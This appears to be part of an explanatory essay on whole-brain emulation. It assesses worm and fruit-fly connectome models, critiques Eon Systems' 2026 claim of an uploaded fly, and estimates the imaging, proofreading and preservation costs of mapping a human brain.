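Recent models have a narrower scope. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) simulates only a core group of the neurons that help choose between forward and backward movement. It stimulates them one at a time and compares the results with a measured map of responses, which is a much better test than checking whether a simulated worm crawls. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts the worm's movements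 from its neural activity, and its neural activity from its body shape. Because each experiment records only some of the neurons, the model treats neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. This allows prediction from incomplete data but leaves out how neurons influence each other.

### Too few measurements, or the wrong kind of map?

One explanation is that nobody has measured the worm thoroughly enough. Haspel and colleagues hold this view, and the steady improvement that Simeon and colleagues found with more data supports it, although the two groups overlap and so are not independent. The other explanation is that a wiring diagram is the wrong level of description. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the worm shows that wiring alone doesn't contain enough information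 to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

These explanations conflict less than they seem to. More maps like the one from 1986 would probably not have produced a working worm, because the known connections could not account for the measured responses even with the best-fitting strengths and signs. In that sense, the wiring diagram is the wrong level. But researchers can measure the missing parts in a worm, such as neuropeptides, receptors and the response of each cell, and for most neurons they haven't. There is also little reason yet to give up on neurons as the basic units, because the measured responses between them predicted spontaneous activity well. If researchers carried out the full proposal and the model still failed in moving worms, they would have to look inside the cells, since some worm neurons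 seem to process separate signals in different branches.

The worm may also be an unusual case. Most of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes. Its body is so small that a neuropeptide can quickly drift from one neuron to another. Randi and colleagues point out that distance might make such signals slower or weaker in a mammal's brain. Signals between human neurons might therefore follow the wiring more closely than the worm's do. But worm researchers can stimulate every neuron in thousands of living animals and use the results to correct a poor map, which nobody could do with a human brain.

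## Was a fruit fly uploaded in 2026?

No. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. Its video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and eating drew millions of views. Eon had connected an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. The brain model chose from a few actions, and ready-made controllers carried out most of them.

The research behind the video deserves more attention than the claim. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm *C. elegans*, and it can navigate over distances, interact with other flies and form long-term memories. The worm's wiring diagram was a poor guide to how its neurons respond to one another, but the fly's has been a better one, at least for some short pathways between the senses and the muscles.

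### The FlyWire map

The FlyWire consortium mapped the brain of one seven-day-old female fly. Dorkenwald and colleagues published the map in 2024 as *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The map contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. An earlier version had 127,978 neurons because the visual areas were only about 80 percent complete, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. The two versions largely explain why accounts of the same brain model give neuron counts from 125,000 to 140,000.

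Unlike the 1986 map of the worm, FlyWire shows the wiring of a single animal. But it covers only the brain, not the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The nerve cord has roughly 15,000 neurons that turn the brain's commands into movements of the legs and wings.

### A brain model with one adjustable number

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned the earlier version of the map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. All are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the same properties. Each rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45, and then cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

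The connections come from the map. If neuron j has n synapses onto neuron i, the strength of that connection is

w = s × n × W

The sign s is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Electron microscopy doesn't show this directly, so the team used software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter from the appearance of its synapses. They counted a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate. W, the effect of a single synapse, is the only number they adjusted. They set it to 0.275 millivolts, which made a feeding neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate when the fly's sugar sensors fired 100 times per second.

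When neuron j fires, it adds w to the input of neuron i after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. That input fades within a few milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly. By these equations, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses, so a neuron usually needs several inputs close together in time. No neurons fire until someone stimulates the model.

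The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts its largest segment. Stimulating the model's sugar sensors activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 runs. The model also made the new prediction that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding. When the researchers used light to activate those neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis in response to a weak sugar solution.

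### What the 91 percent measured

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 percent of them matched the results. Most were yes-or-no predictions about particular kinds of neuron, such as whether activating one makes the fly extend its proboscis.

The largest set came from a screen of 106 cell types. The model predicted that 11 would trigger the movement, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 cell types, or 95 percent. But so few cell types trigger the movement that predicting "no" for all of them would have been right 87 percent of the time. Excluding this screen, the model's accuracy was 84 percent, which is still good for a model with one fitted number.

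Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, and co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross later presented such figures as accuracy of behaviour. Andregg cited "91% behavior accuracy" on X, and The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behaviour, could not work out what it meant. Wissner-Gross wrote, in a text that Human Progress reposted, that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy, a figure that may come from the screen. Neither percentage measures how closely a virtual fly behaves like a real one. The 2024 model had no body, and its tests covered feeding and antennal grooming, not walking, flight or courtship.

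The model failed on a cell type called Usnea, which seems to signal with neuropeptides, the same kind of molecule that models of the worm leave out. It also failed on some inhibitory neurons, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect. Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly wherever a circuit depends on neuropeptides or on constant background activity.

### What Eon added

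In its announcement of 8 March, Eon Systems (2026) wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, and that it was working to give the fly a rich environment. Andregg called it "in our view, a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

Eon Systems' technical post two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more careful. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, activates matching sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' brain model, and activity spreads through the model. Software then reads a few output neurons, mostly descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and turns their activity into instructions for the body. The resulting movement changes what the fly senses next.

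The body is NeuroMechFly, which researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 joints. Its second version added virtual eyes and antennae, as EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* explains. It also came with controllers that can make it walk.

| In the video | What the brain model supplied | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
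| Walking | A signal for forward speed from one type of descending neuron | A controller trained to imitate real flies moved the six legs |
| Turning | Signals from two types of descending neuron | The same controller carried out the turn |
| Grooming | A pathway from touch sensors on the antennae to descending neurons for grooming | A controller moved the front legs |
| Feeding | A pathway from sugar sensors to MN9 | Eon's software translated MN9's activity into feeding |
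| Vision | Very little | A separate model of the fly's visual system produced activity that hardly affected behaviour |

The grooming and feeding pathways did come from the wiring, but Shiu and colleagues had already demonstrated both without a body. Eon's contribution was to connect the parts. It had not released the code for this when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* covered the announcement.

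Eon compares its use of descending neurons to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means the model leaves out a lot. The nerve cord is a large part of a real fly's engine, and Eon's model has none. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, while Eon used a handful and manually set how strongly each one affects the body. The company acknowledged that its model largely lacks hunger, learning and hormones, and that its results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

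A virtual fly can also walk convincingly without a brain map. Researchers at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, built another virtual body that walks and flies along complicated paths. Its controller is an artificial neural network trained to copy the movements of real flies, according to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*.

### "Partial upload"

Kenneth Hayworth, a fly neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, called the video misleading. He accused Eon of claiming a success the field had not yet achieved, partly to attract investors. His objection carries some weight because he wants uploading to succeed. The experts who spoke to The Verge also found the technical post insufficient, although it was more cautious than the posts on X.

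The Carboncopies Foundation's warning about ready-made bodies applies here, and the foundation raised two other problems. The virtual world may have been so simple that only one action made sense at any moment. And the glowing neurons beside the walking fly showed the activity of the separate vision model, not the activity that steered the body. A script with three rules (clean off dust, eat sugar, and otherwise head for food) could have produced a very similar video.

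Eon's defenders made narrower claims than the company's headline. One of its founders, now an adviser, called the fly a "partial upload" and said the brain model controlled the body much as a person controls a video-game character. The founder was impressed that such a crude model of the wiring produced anything like animal behaviour, and took this as weak evidence that brains may be fairly easy to simulate. Andregg likewise argued that uploading comes in levels. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap and also advises Eon, said only that it would be exciting to see what works and what doesn't.

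The adviser's argument is reasonable for the 2024 model, whose predictions could have been wrong but were mostly right. It gives little support to the video, because the legs would have moved realistically even if the brain model had been wrong. "Partial upload" is also too vague to be useful. If it covers any model that uses real wiring, Shiu and colleagues had already made one before Eon added a body. The phrase also suggests that part of a particular fly's mind has been copied, but nobody compared the model with the fly whose brain FlyWire mapped.

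### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

Brunton and colleagues built their "digital sphinx", the worm model that makes a fly's body walk, largely in response to Eon. They trained the link between network and body by reinforcement learning, in which software repeatedly tries small changes and keeps those that earn a higher reward. In this case, the reward was for moving the legs as real flies do.

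The journal *eLife* published the preprint with comments from three reviewers, who all thought the warning was worthwhile but had reservations about the evidence. The first reviewer pointed out that Brunton and colleagues hadn't tested their claim that a random network would work as well as the worm's, and asked them to try a random network, a shuffled worm connectome, and some simpler source of changing signals.

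The second reviewer noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the training may have used a real rhythm in the worm's network to time the steps. The third made a similar point and doubted that the worm's network could as easily support less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight. This reviewer also asked how anyone could have found out that the model was meaningless if its builders had not known from the start.

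The sphinx shows that lifelike walking is weak evidence of an accurate brain model, but the wiring can still matter. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, also trained a controller by reinforcement learning, but used the fly's connectome as its structure. Their controller learned from less practice than controllers with other structures. This makes the fly's wiring a useful starting point for engineers, but the trained controller's success is not evidence that the fly's neurons work the same way.

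The sphinx also differs from Eon's method in that its links between brain and body were trained, while Eon chose them by hand. In both cases, though, a component outside the connectome coordinated the legs. Researchers can test whether the wiring contributes anything by scrambling it, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

### The male map and the games

In September 2026, Google and Janelia released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord after about ten years of work. The map covers about 166,700 neurons and roughly 125 million synapses. Because it includes the nerve cord, modellers can follow a signal from a sense organ to the neurons that control the muscles.

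Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. In *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, Leong (2026) describes how Alex Wormuth fed images from the shooting game *Doom* into the model's sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to move the player. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons as a kind of punishment. Jessica Paquette used the map to control Mario in *Super Mario 64*, where he often ran straight into walls. Another programmer had the model play *Beat Saber*, in which players slice blocks in time to music.

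Leong thought the games showed that the map was useful in practice. Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who looked at the code where he could find it, was less convinced. He wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly's creator said it had been trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others. The fly made little use of what it saw, so it had mostly learned a fixed sequence of moves.

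Other programmers trained a flexible artificial network on top of the connectome, much as in the digital sphinx. Some used backpropagation to train the connectome model itself. With enough training, either method can make a network play a game even if its original wiring didn't suit the task. Mineault welcomed the public interest but concluded that "the connectome is beside the point" in such projects.

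### What the wiring can do without training

Two studies from late 2026 avoided the problem of training by leaving the network unchanged. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used a separate map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, called BANC, and kept the neuron settings from Shiu and colleagues. They first tested 15 pathways with known functions against success criteria they had written down in advance, and seven passed. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2 percent of the target neuron's input. One failure had a clear cause: the main escape neuron reaches the jump muscle's motor neuron through electrical junctions that the map doesn't record.

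They then put the network in NeuroMechFly, where it reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources. With scrambled wiring it reached 18 percent. This looks like the evidence that Eon's video lacked, but the turning came from a rule that the researchers had written:

turn towards the odour ∝ valence × difference in odour between the two sides

Valence is a single number that the program calculates from the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning. It is positive when the neurons that promote approach are more active than those that promote avoidance. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the set-up and tested what happened when he held this number constant.

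| Network | Sources reached, valence from the network | Sources reached, valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 of 32 | 23.5 of 32 |
| Scrambled wiring | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 2.7 | 24.8 |

Once the valence was fixed, the real wiring gave no advantage. The rebuilt version scored 71 percent against the original's 95, so it isn't a perfect replication. But Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their navigation tests measure what the connectome supplies to the rule, not whether it computes the turn. Scrambling the wiring shows only that the behaviour depends on some output of the network, which here was one number.

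The researchers also tested learning by adding a rule that weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body when the fly receives punishment along with an odour. After six training sessions, none of 20 virtual flies approached the odour. But punishment without any odour had the same effect, so the flies had not learned to connect the two. Although the map had the right connections, using synapse counts as strengths made the mushroom body's neurons far too active. About 68 percent of them responded to an odour, compared with 5 to 10 percent in real flies, and most kept firing when there was no odour. After the researchers reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent, the flies learned to avoid an odour only if punishment had accompanied it.

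Muñoz Arias also ran both the male map and BANC in virtual bodies, with labelled substitutes for anything the wiring could not do. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend. Pushing a leg joint activated the motor neurons that resist the push, and in the male model this reflex persisted when he replaced the simulated muscles with various motors and springs. An approaching object triggered a take-off signal in the male model but not in the female one. The feeding response disappeared when he scrambled connections across the whole nervous system but persisted when he swapped connection partners only within each cell type. For feeding, the pattern of connections between cell types seems to matter more than the exact wiring of one fly.

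The models could not hold the body upright or walk on six legs. In free flight, they tipped over within about a quarter of a second. Sugar on the feet makes real flies extend the proboscis, but neither model responded to it. The successes also involve some guesswork, since the leg reflex appeared when Muñoz Arias capped the joint sensors' firing rate at 200 times per second but not when he capped it at 100. He suggests the missing coordination could depend on true synaptic strengths, neuromodulators, electrical junctions or a more accurate body.

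### Grading the best fly model

Muñoz Arias's model of a male fly is probably the best candidate for an uploaded fly, because it covers the brain and nerve cord and separates the wiring's contribution from that of the engineered parts. The table applies the scales from Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 review, which came too early to include this model, so some grades are debatable.

| Dimension | Grade | Minimum for emulation | Reason |
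|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 3 | 3 | One animal's map, though without most electrical junctions |
| Share of neurons | 2 or 3 | 2 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Cell types | 1 | 2 | Neurons differ in their wiring and sign, but not in how they work |
| Plasticity | 0 | None | Connection strengths never change |
| Neuron detail | 2 | 2 | Point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | 0 | None | Absent |
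| Time resolution | 2 | 2 | Steps of 0.1 milliseconds |
| Behaviour | 1 | Not applicable | Reflexes and simple responses |
| Personality | 0 | Not applicable | No evidence of an individual fly's traits |
| Range of situations | 1 | Not applicable | A few familiar ones |
| How long learning lasts | 0 | Not applicable | No learning |

The model falls short of a minimal brain emulation only on cell types. One could argue that it should get grade 2 there, because the map itself distinguishes many types. It would then qualify, even though it cannot stand. The version by Minnick and colleagues might get a point each for plasticity and learning, but the researchers supplied both the learning rule and the punishment signal.

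Higher grades for behaviour would not by themselves justify calling a model an upload of a particular fly. Researchers could test that claim directly by training a living fly to avoid an unusual smell, mapping its brain, and checking whether a model built from that map avoids the same smell without further training. A model built the same way from an untrained fly's brain map should not avoid it.

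## Could a whole human brain be mapped?

Nothing in physics seems to prevent mapping a whole human brain. Researchers can take as long as they need to image a chemically preserved dead brain, whereas they can record only a limited amount from a living one. But by 2025, the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses was about a millionth of the whole, and people had checked only a small part of that piece.

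The main difficulty is size. According to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), a fruit fly's brain has a volume of 0.0175 cubic millimetres, a mouse's about 500, and a human's about 1.2 million. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large as a mouse's, and almost 70 million times as large as the fly brains that researchers have finished mapping.

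### From a dead brain to a wiring diagram

Mapping a brain starts with a fixative, a chemical such as formaldehyde that links a cell's proteins together to hold its structure in place. In laboratory animals, technicians pump the fixative through the blood vessels at death. They later cut the brain into pieces small enough to handle and stain them to make cell membranes or proteins stand out. For electron microscopy, they slice each piece thinly. For expansion microscopy, they soak it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly.

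After software traces the neurons in the brain images, people check for two kinds of mistake. In a split error, the software has broken one neuron into several pieces. In a merge error, it has joined parts of different neurons.

The images have to be very fine. The thinnest axons (a neuron's output fibres) are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is narrower still. Researchers usually want voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, that are 10 to 20 nanometres across. They also need the software to make almost no mistakes, because an axon passes through so many images. If p is the chance of losing the axon from one image to the next, and n is the number of images, then

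chance of tracing the whole axon = (1 − p)ⁿ

At 20 nanometres per image, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software lost the axon once in 100,000 images on average, it would trace the full millimetre 61 percent of the time. Axons in a human brain can be ten centimetres long and pass through five million images. At the same error rate, the software would practically never trace one to the end.

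### Electron microscopes or swollen tissue

Nearly all existing maps with visible synapses come from electron microscopes. The fastest ones split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the average at only 100 to 200 million after accounting for downtime and sample changes.

Ordinary light microscopes can't show synapses properly, because they blur details smaller than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this by enlarging the tissue. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used it in a method called LICONN, which expands tissue repeatedly and stains its proteins densely enough for software to trace the neurons. They tested it on mouse cortex and hippocampus, and their tracing was about as accurate as tracing from good electron microscopy.

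| | Multi-beam electron microscopy | LICONN |
|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | A few nanometres across, but sections are often 30 to 50 nanometres thick | About 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth |
| Average speed | 100 to 200 million voxels per second | 17 million voxels per second |
| Equipment | $0.5 million to $10 million per microscope | A standard confocal microscope, which costs far less |
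| Molecular information | Very little | Several chosen proteins, in the same images as the wiring |

LICONN can label the proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. It can also show gap junctions, the electrical connections missing from the fly maps, although the protein it labelled for this belongs to astrocytes, which are not neurons. Its developers trained software to predict the locations of some proteins from structure alone, which could reduce the number of stains needed for a large brain.

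LICONN was slow mainly because it used an ordinary microscope. ExA-SPIM, which lights up one thin sheet of expanded tissue at a time, records about 950 million voxels per second, roughly 56 times LICONN's rate. It has imaged whole mouse brains, but too coarsely to trace every neuron. Combining LICONN's tissue preparation with a microscope that fast would make expansion microscopy faster than electron microscopy. This may be hard, because expanding the tissue spreads its glowing labels through a much larger volume, which dims the image, and a fast microscope has less time to collect light from each voxel.

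X-rays can pass through thicker pieces of tissue. The SYNAPSE collaboration uses synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays, and has scanned tissue at one cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, a single X-ray beam could cover a human brain in 2.3 years, but with voxels 300 nanometres wide, which are too large to show synapses. Expanding the tissue tenfold in each direction would reduce the effective voxel width to 30 nanometres, but it would also increase the brain's volume 1,000 times, so the scan would take about 2,300 years of beam time. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) reported enough contrast in expanded tissue to see cell bodies, but seeing synapses this way is still theoretical.

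### A cubic millimetre of mouse and one of human

The best-known mammalian map, from a project called MICrONS, covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Researchers filmed the activity of neurons there while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into about 25,000 sections. The project took more than 150 scientists seven years and produced 1.6 petabytes (1,600 terabytes) of data, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. (The magazine's figure of 200,000 neurons probably includes other cells.) When they wrote in 2025, people had fully proofread about 1,700 of the neurons, less than 2 percent.

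MICrONS covers 0.2 percent of a mouse brain. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or about 2 percent. According to Schons, the US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to scan about 3 percent of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the team behind the 2026 map of a male fly also intends its methods for vertebrates such as mice.

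Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the largest human map in 2024, using tissue that surgeons removed while treating a patient's epilepsy. They imaged 1.05 cubic millimetres of cortex, and software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it. The original release included only 104 proofread neurons, and reviewers spent more than three and a half hours on each. Even those neurons are incomplete, because the tissue was a slab only 170 micrometres thick and most long branches run out of it.

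Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for the sample's share of the brain, 0.00007 percent and 0.000001 percent. Dividing the sample's 1.05 cubic millimetres by a brain volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres gives about 0.00009 percent. The first figure is close to this, and would fit a brain of 1.4 litres instead of 1.2. The second is nearly 90 times too small, perhaps because someone wrote one millionth as 0.000001 and then added a percent sign.

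### Scanning one human brain

With voxels 10 nanometres wide, each millimetre is 100,000 voxels long. The whole brain then contains

1.2 million × 100,000³ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

At two bytes per voxel, that is 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. As a check, the human cortex sample produced about 1.4 petabytes, which scales up to 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for the world's total digital storage in 2025, so one uncompressed scan would take up about 15 percent of it.

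Recent methods have compressed brain images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would bring the scan down to about 19 exabytes (19 million terabytes). A few of the largest data centres could probably hold that. Imaging the brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits per second before compression, and Google has reported moving up to 13,000 terabits per second inside a data centre. Labelling many proteins would multiply the scan's size and data rate, by 30 if it used 30 separate colours. The data would be expensive to store, but they don't look like the main obstacle.

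The imaging itself is harder. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so

microscope-years = total voxels / (voxels per second × 31.6 million)

An electron microscope averaging 200 million voxels per second would cover 6.3 cubic millimetres a year. Twenty of them would need four years for a mouse brain (a projection, not a scan that anyone has completed), and a human brain would take 190,000 microscope-years. The same calculation gives these results for the other methods:

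| Method | Volume per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain | Microscopes needed to finish in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 200 million voxels per second | 6.3 mm³ | 190,000 | 19,000 |
| Electron microscopy, 100 million voxels per second | 3.2 mm³ | 380,000 | 38,000 |
| LICONN as tested (0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours) | 1.3 mm³ | 900,000 | 90,000 |
| LICONN tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed (hypothetical) | 75 mm³ | 16,000 | 1,600 |

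Zanichelli and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes for a ten-year scan, which falls between the first two rows. The two expansion rows look somewhat better than they should because LICONN's voxels are about 26 nanometres deep. With voxels of 10 nanometres in every direction, the totals in those two rows would be about 2.4 times higher, or nearly 40,000 microscope-years for the hypothetical method. Each extra round of labelling would also require imaging the tissue again.

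Still, one very large project could plausibly use 1,600 microscopes. At $250,000 each, they would cost $400 million. By comparison, 19,000 electron microscopes would cost between $9.5 billion and $190 billion before maintenance, based on the price range Zanichelli and colleagues give.

Either method would require preparing tissue on an industrial scale. Cutting the whole brain the way MICrONS cut its cubic millimetre would produce about 30 billion sections, although wider sections would reduce the number. Expanding the brain 16-fold in each direction would turn 1.2 litres of tissue into almost 5,000 litres of gel. Nobody has tried expansion near that scale, and pieces that swell unevenly or differ from batch to batch would be hard to fit back together. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the facilities needed for a human map to modern semiconductor plants.

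### Tracing errors and the cost of a map

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, a 165-fold drop in roughly forty years. Schons calculates that a complete map on a billion-dollar budget would have to cost about $10 per neuron for a mouse and about one cent per neuron for a human. To reach the human figure, costs would have to fall another 10,000-fold from the zebrafish level.

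The past trend is also a poor guide to mammals, because their neurons are larger and have more branches. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. For a pyramidal neuron, a common type in the mouse's cortex, correcting only the part of the axon near the cell body takes about 40 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues assume outsourced work costs $10 an hour, so correcting that part of one axon would cost about $400.

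In 2023, the British charity Wellcome published a report on what a complete mouse map would take. It put proofreading at about 100,000 person-years. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, adapted the report's costs:

| Stage | Estimated cost for one mouse brain |
|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million over five years |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons by computer | $800 million over two years |
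| Proofreading | $7 billion to $21 billion over 7 to 15 years |

Proofreading therefore made up 86 to 95 percent of the total. Two years later, Google released PATHFINDER, software that assembles fragments into possible neurons and uses a second model to judge whether each is shaped like a real one. On images of mouse cortex, it let people proofread up to 84 times as much tissue in the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that other researchers still need to confirm this on other data, including other kinds of images. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, September 2025) still called manual proofreading the bottleneck and proposed automating more of it.

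Schons now thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million. He gives PATHFINDER's pace as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If those are hours of human work, a whole mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about $74 million at $10 an hour. That would leave only $26 million for everything else, but Wellcome expected imaging alone to cost $200 million to $300 million. The $100 million estimate therefore depends on expansion making imaging much cheaper, or on software removing most of the remaining human work. Later in the essay, Schons puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, assuming that proofreading is almost fully automated. The higher figure for a first map seems more realistic.

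Mapping a human brain would still be extremely expensive. At PATHFINDER's pace, proofreading would take about 18 billion hours, or about nine million people working full-time for a year, and would cost $180 billion at the same wage. Imaging at Wellcome's price per cubic millimetre would cost another $480 billion to $720 billion. Schons suggests about $100 billion for a first human map by multiplying his mouse estimate by 1,000, but scaling by brain volume would mean multiplying by 2,400.

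These costs could fall quickly, especially for proofreading, because people do it by judging images on a computer, and each neuron they correct can be used to train better software. If automation reduced the human work by another factor of 100, proofreading would cost $1.8 billion. Better AI would do less to lower the cost of the physical work of fixing, cutting, staining and imaging the tissue.

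E11 Bio's own method, PRISM, makes neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes for marker proteins into a living animal's brain, and each neuron they reach makes its own random mix of those proteins. After the animal's death, technicians expand the tissue and stain it in several rounds to read each neuron's mix as a barcode. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is missing. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, describe a pilot study of about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Combining barcodes with shape made automatic tracing of the labelled neurons eight times as accurate.

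PRISM's proteins can form more than 100,000 combinations, or barcodes, according to Addgene's *E11 Bio PRISM Collection*. In a human brain, about 860,000 neurons would share each barcode, so software would also have to use their position and shape to tell them apart. Using 25 proteins, each either present or absent, would give 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about ten million neurons in a human brain, or roughly one in 8,000, would then have the same barcode as a neuron they connect to.

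For people, the harder problem is delivering the genes to neurons. A virus injected into the blood currently reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. The neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so someone who wanted a barcoded map of her brain would need gene therapy throughout it before she died. Barcodes therefore seem more likely to help with mice than with a first human map, which would probably have to rely on software that traces neurons by shape.

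### Preserving the brain

A human brain also has to reach the microscope in good condition. Without oxygen, brain cells start to swell and break down within minutes, and small blood vessels can become blocked, so fixative pumped in later may miss patches of tissue. A single damaged patch can interrupt thousands of axons passing through it. Preservation also has to keep whichever molecules a model turns out to need.

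Soaking the brain in fixative is simpler but slow, because the time a chemical takes to spread through tissue grows with the square of the distance. If both brains were spheres, the centre of a human brain would be about 13 times as far from the surface as the centre of a mouse's. The fixative would take about 180 times as long to get there, and the tissue in the middle could decay before it arrived.

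The best-known demonstration of brain preservation in large animals is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published in 2015. They pumped a strong fixative through the blood vessels, gradually added antifreeze, and cooled the brain to about −135 °C, where it turned glassy without forming ice crystals. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit led by Kenneth Hayworth, awarded the method prizes for preserving a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. Judges examined electron microscope images of samples from different parts of the brains and found the structure well preserved. They did not trace neurons across a whole brain, so the prizes are good evidence that synapses survive but weaker evidence that a complete map is possible.

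The evidence for whole human brains is even weaker. The cortex sample from the epilepsy patient came from living tissue, so it avoided the delay before preservation that follows an ordinary death. To match the conditions of the pig experiments, a medical team would have to be ready before the person died and start pumping fixative within minutes of the heart stopping. Many deaths are too sudden for that, and preparing for an expected death raises legal and ethical questions that don't arise with pigs.

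Researchers could test how well a donated brain is preserved long before anyone could afford to scan all of it. They could image small samples from many regions and check whether software traces axons as well as it does in tissue fresh from surgery. A well-preserved brain could be stored until mapping became cheaper, but better microscopes could not recover structure that had decayed before the fixative reached it.

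## Can a working brain be inferred from its map?

Present evidence suggests that a working brain can be only partly inferred from its map. Researchers have used the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system, along with a good guess about the circuit's purpose, to correctly predict what dozens of kinds of neuron do. Nobody has done this for a whole brain, or for the way a brain changes as it learns. The problem is most serious for people, because researchers can record so little of a living human brain. The Allen Institute acknowledged in May 2026 that a human emulation might still require scientists to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release. With current recording methods, scientists would have to do this for nearly every neuron.

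### What a map leaves out

A working model needs much more than the connections and synapse counts in a connectome.

| Missing information | What it affects | What current maps show |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strength | How much one neuron's spike changes another's voltage | The number and size of synapses, which are rough guides |
| Receptors and ion channels | How long a signal lasts and how readily a neuron fires | Almost nothing with electron microscopy, a few chosen proteins with expansion microscopy |
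| Neuromodulators | How groups of neurons respond in a hungry, alert or frightened animal | Sometimes which neurons release them, rarely which ones respond |
| Electrical junctions | Current that passes directly between cells | Often nothing |
| Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells | The supply of energy, the removal of used transmitter, and possibly signalling | Their shapes, but not their activity |
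| Rules of change | What the brain learns from experience | Nothing direct |

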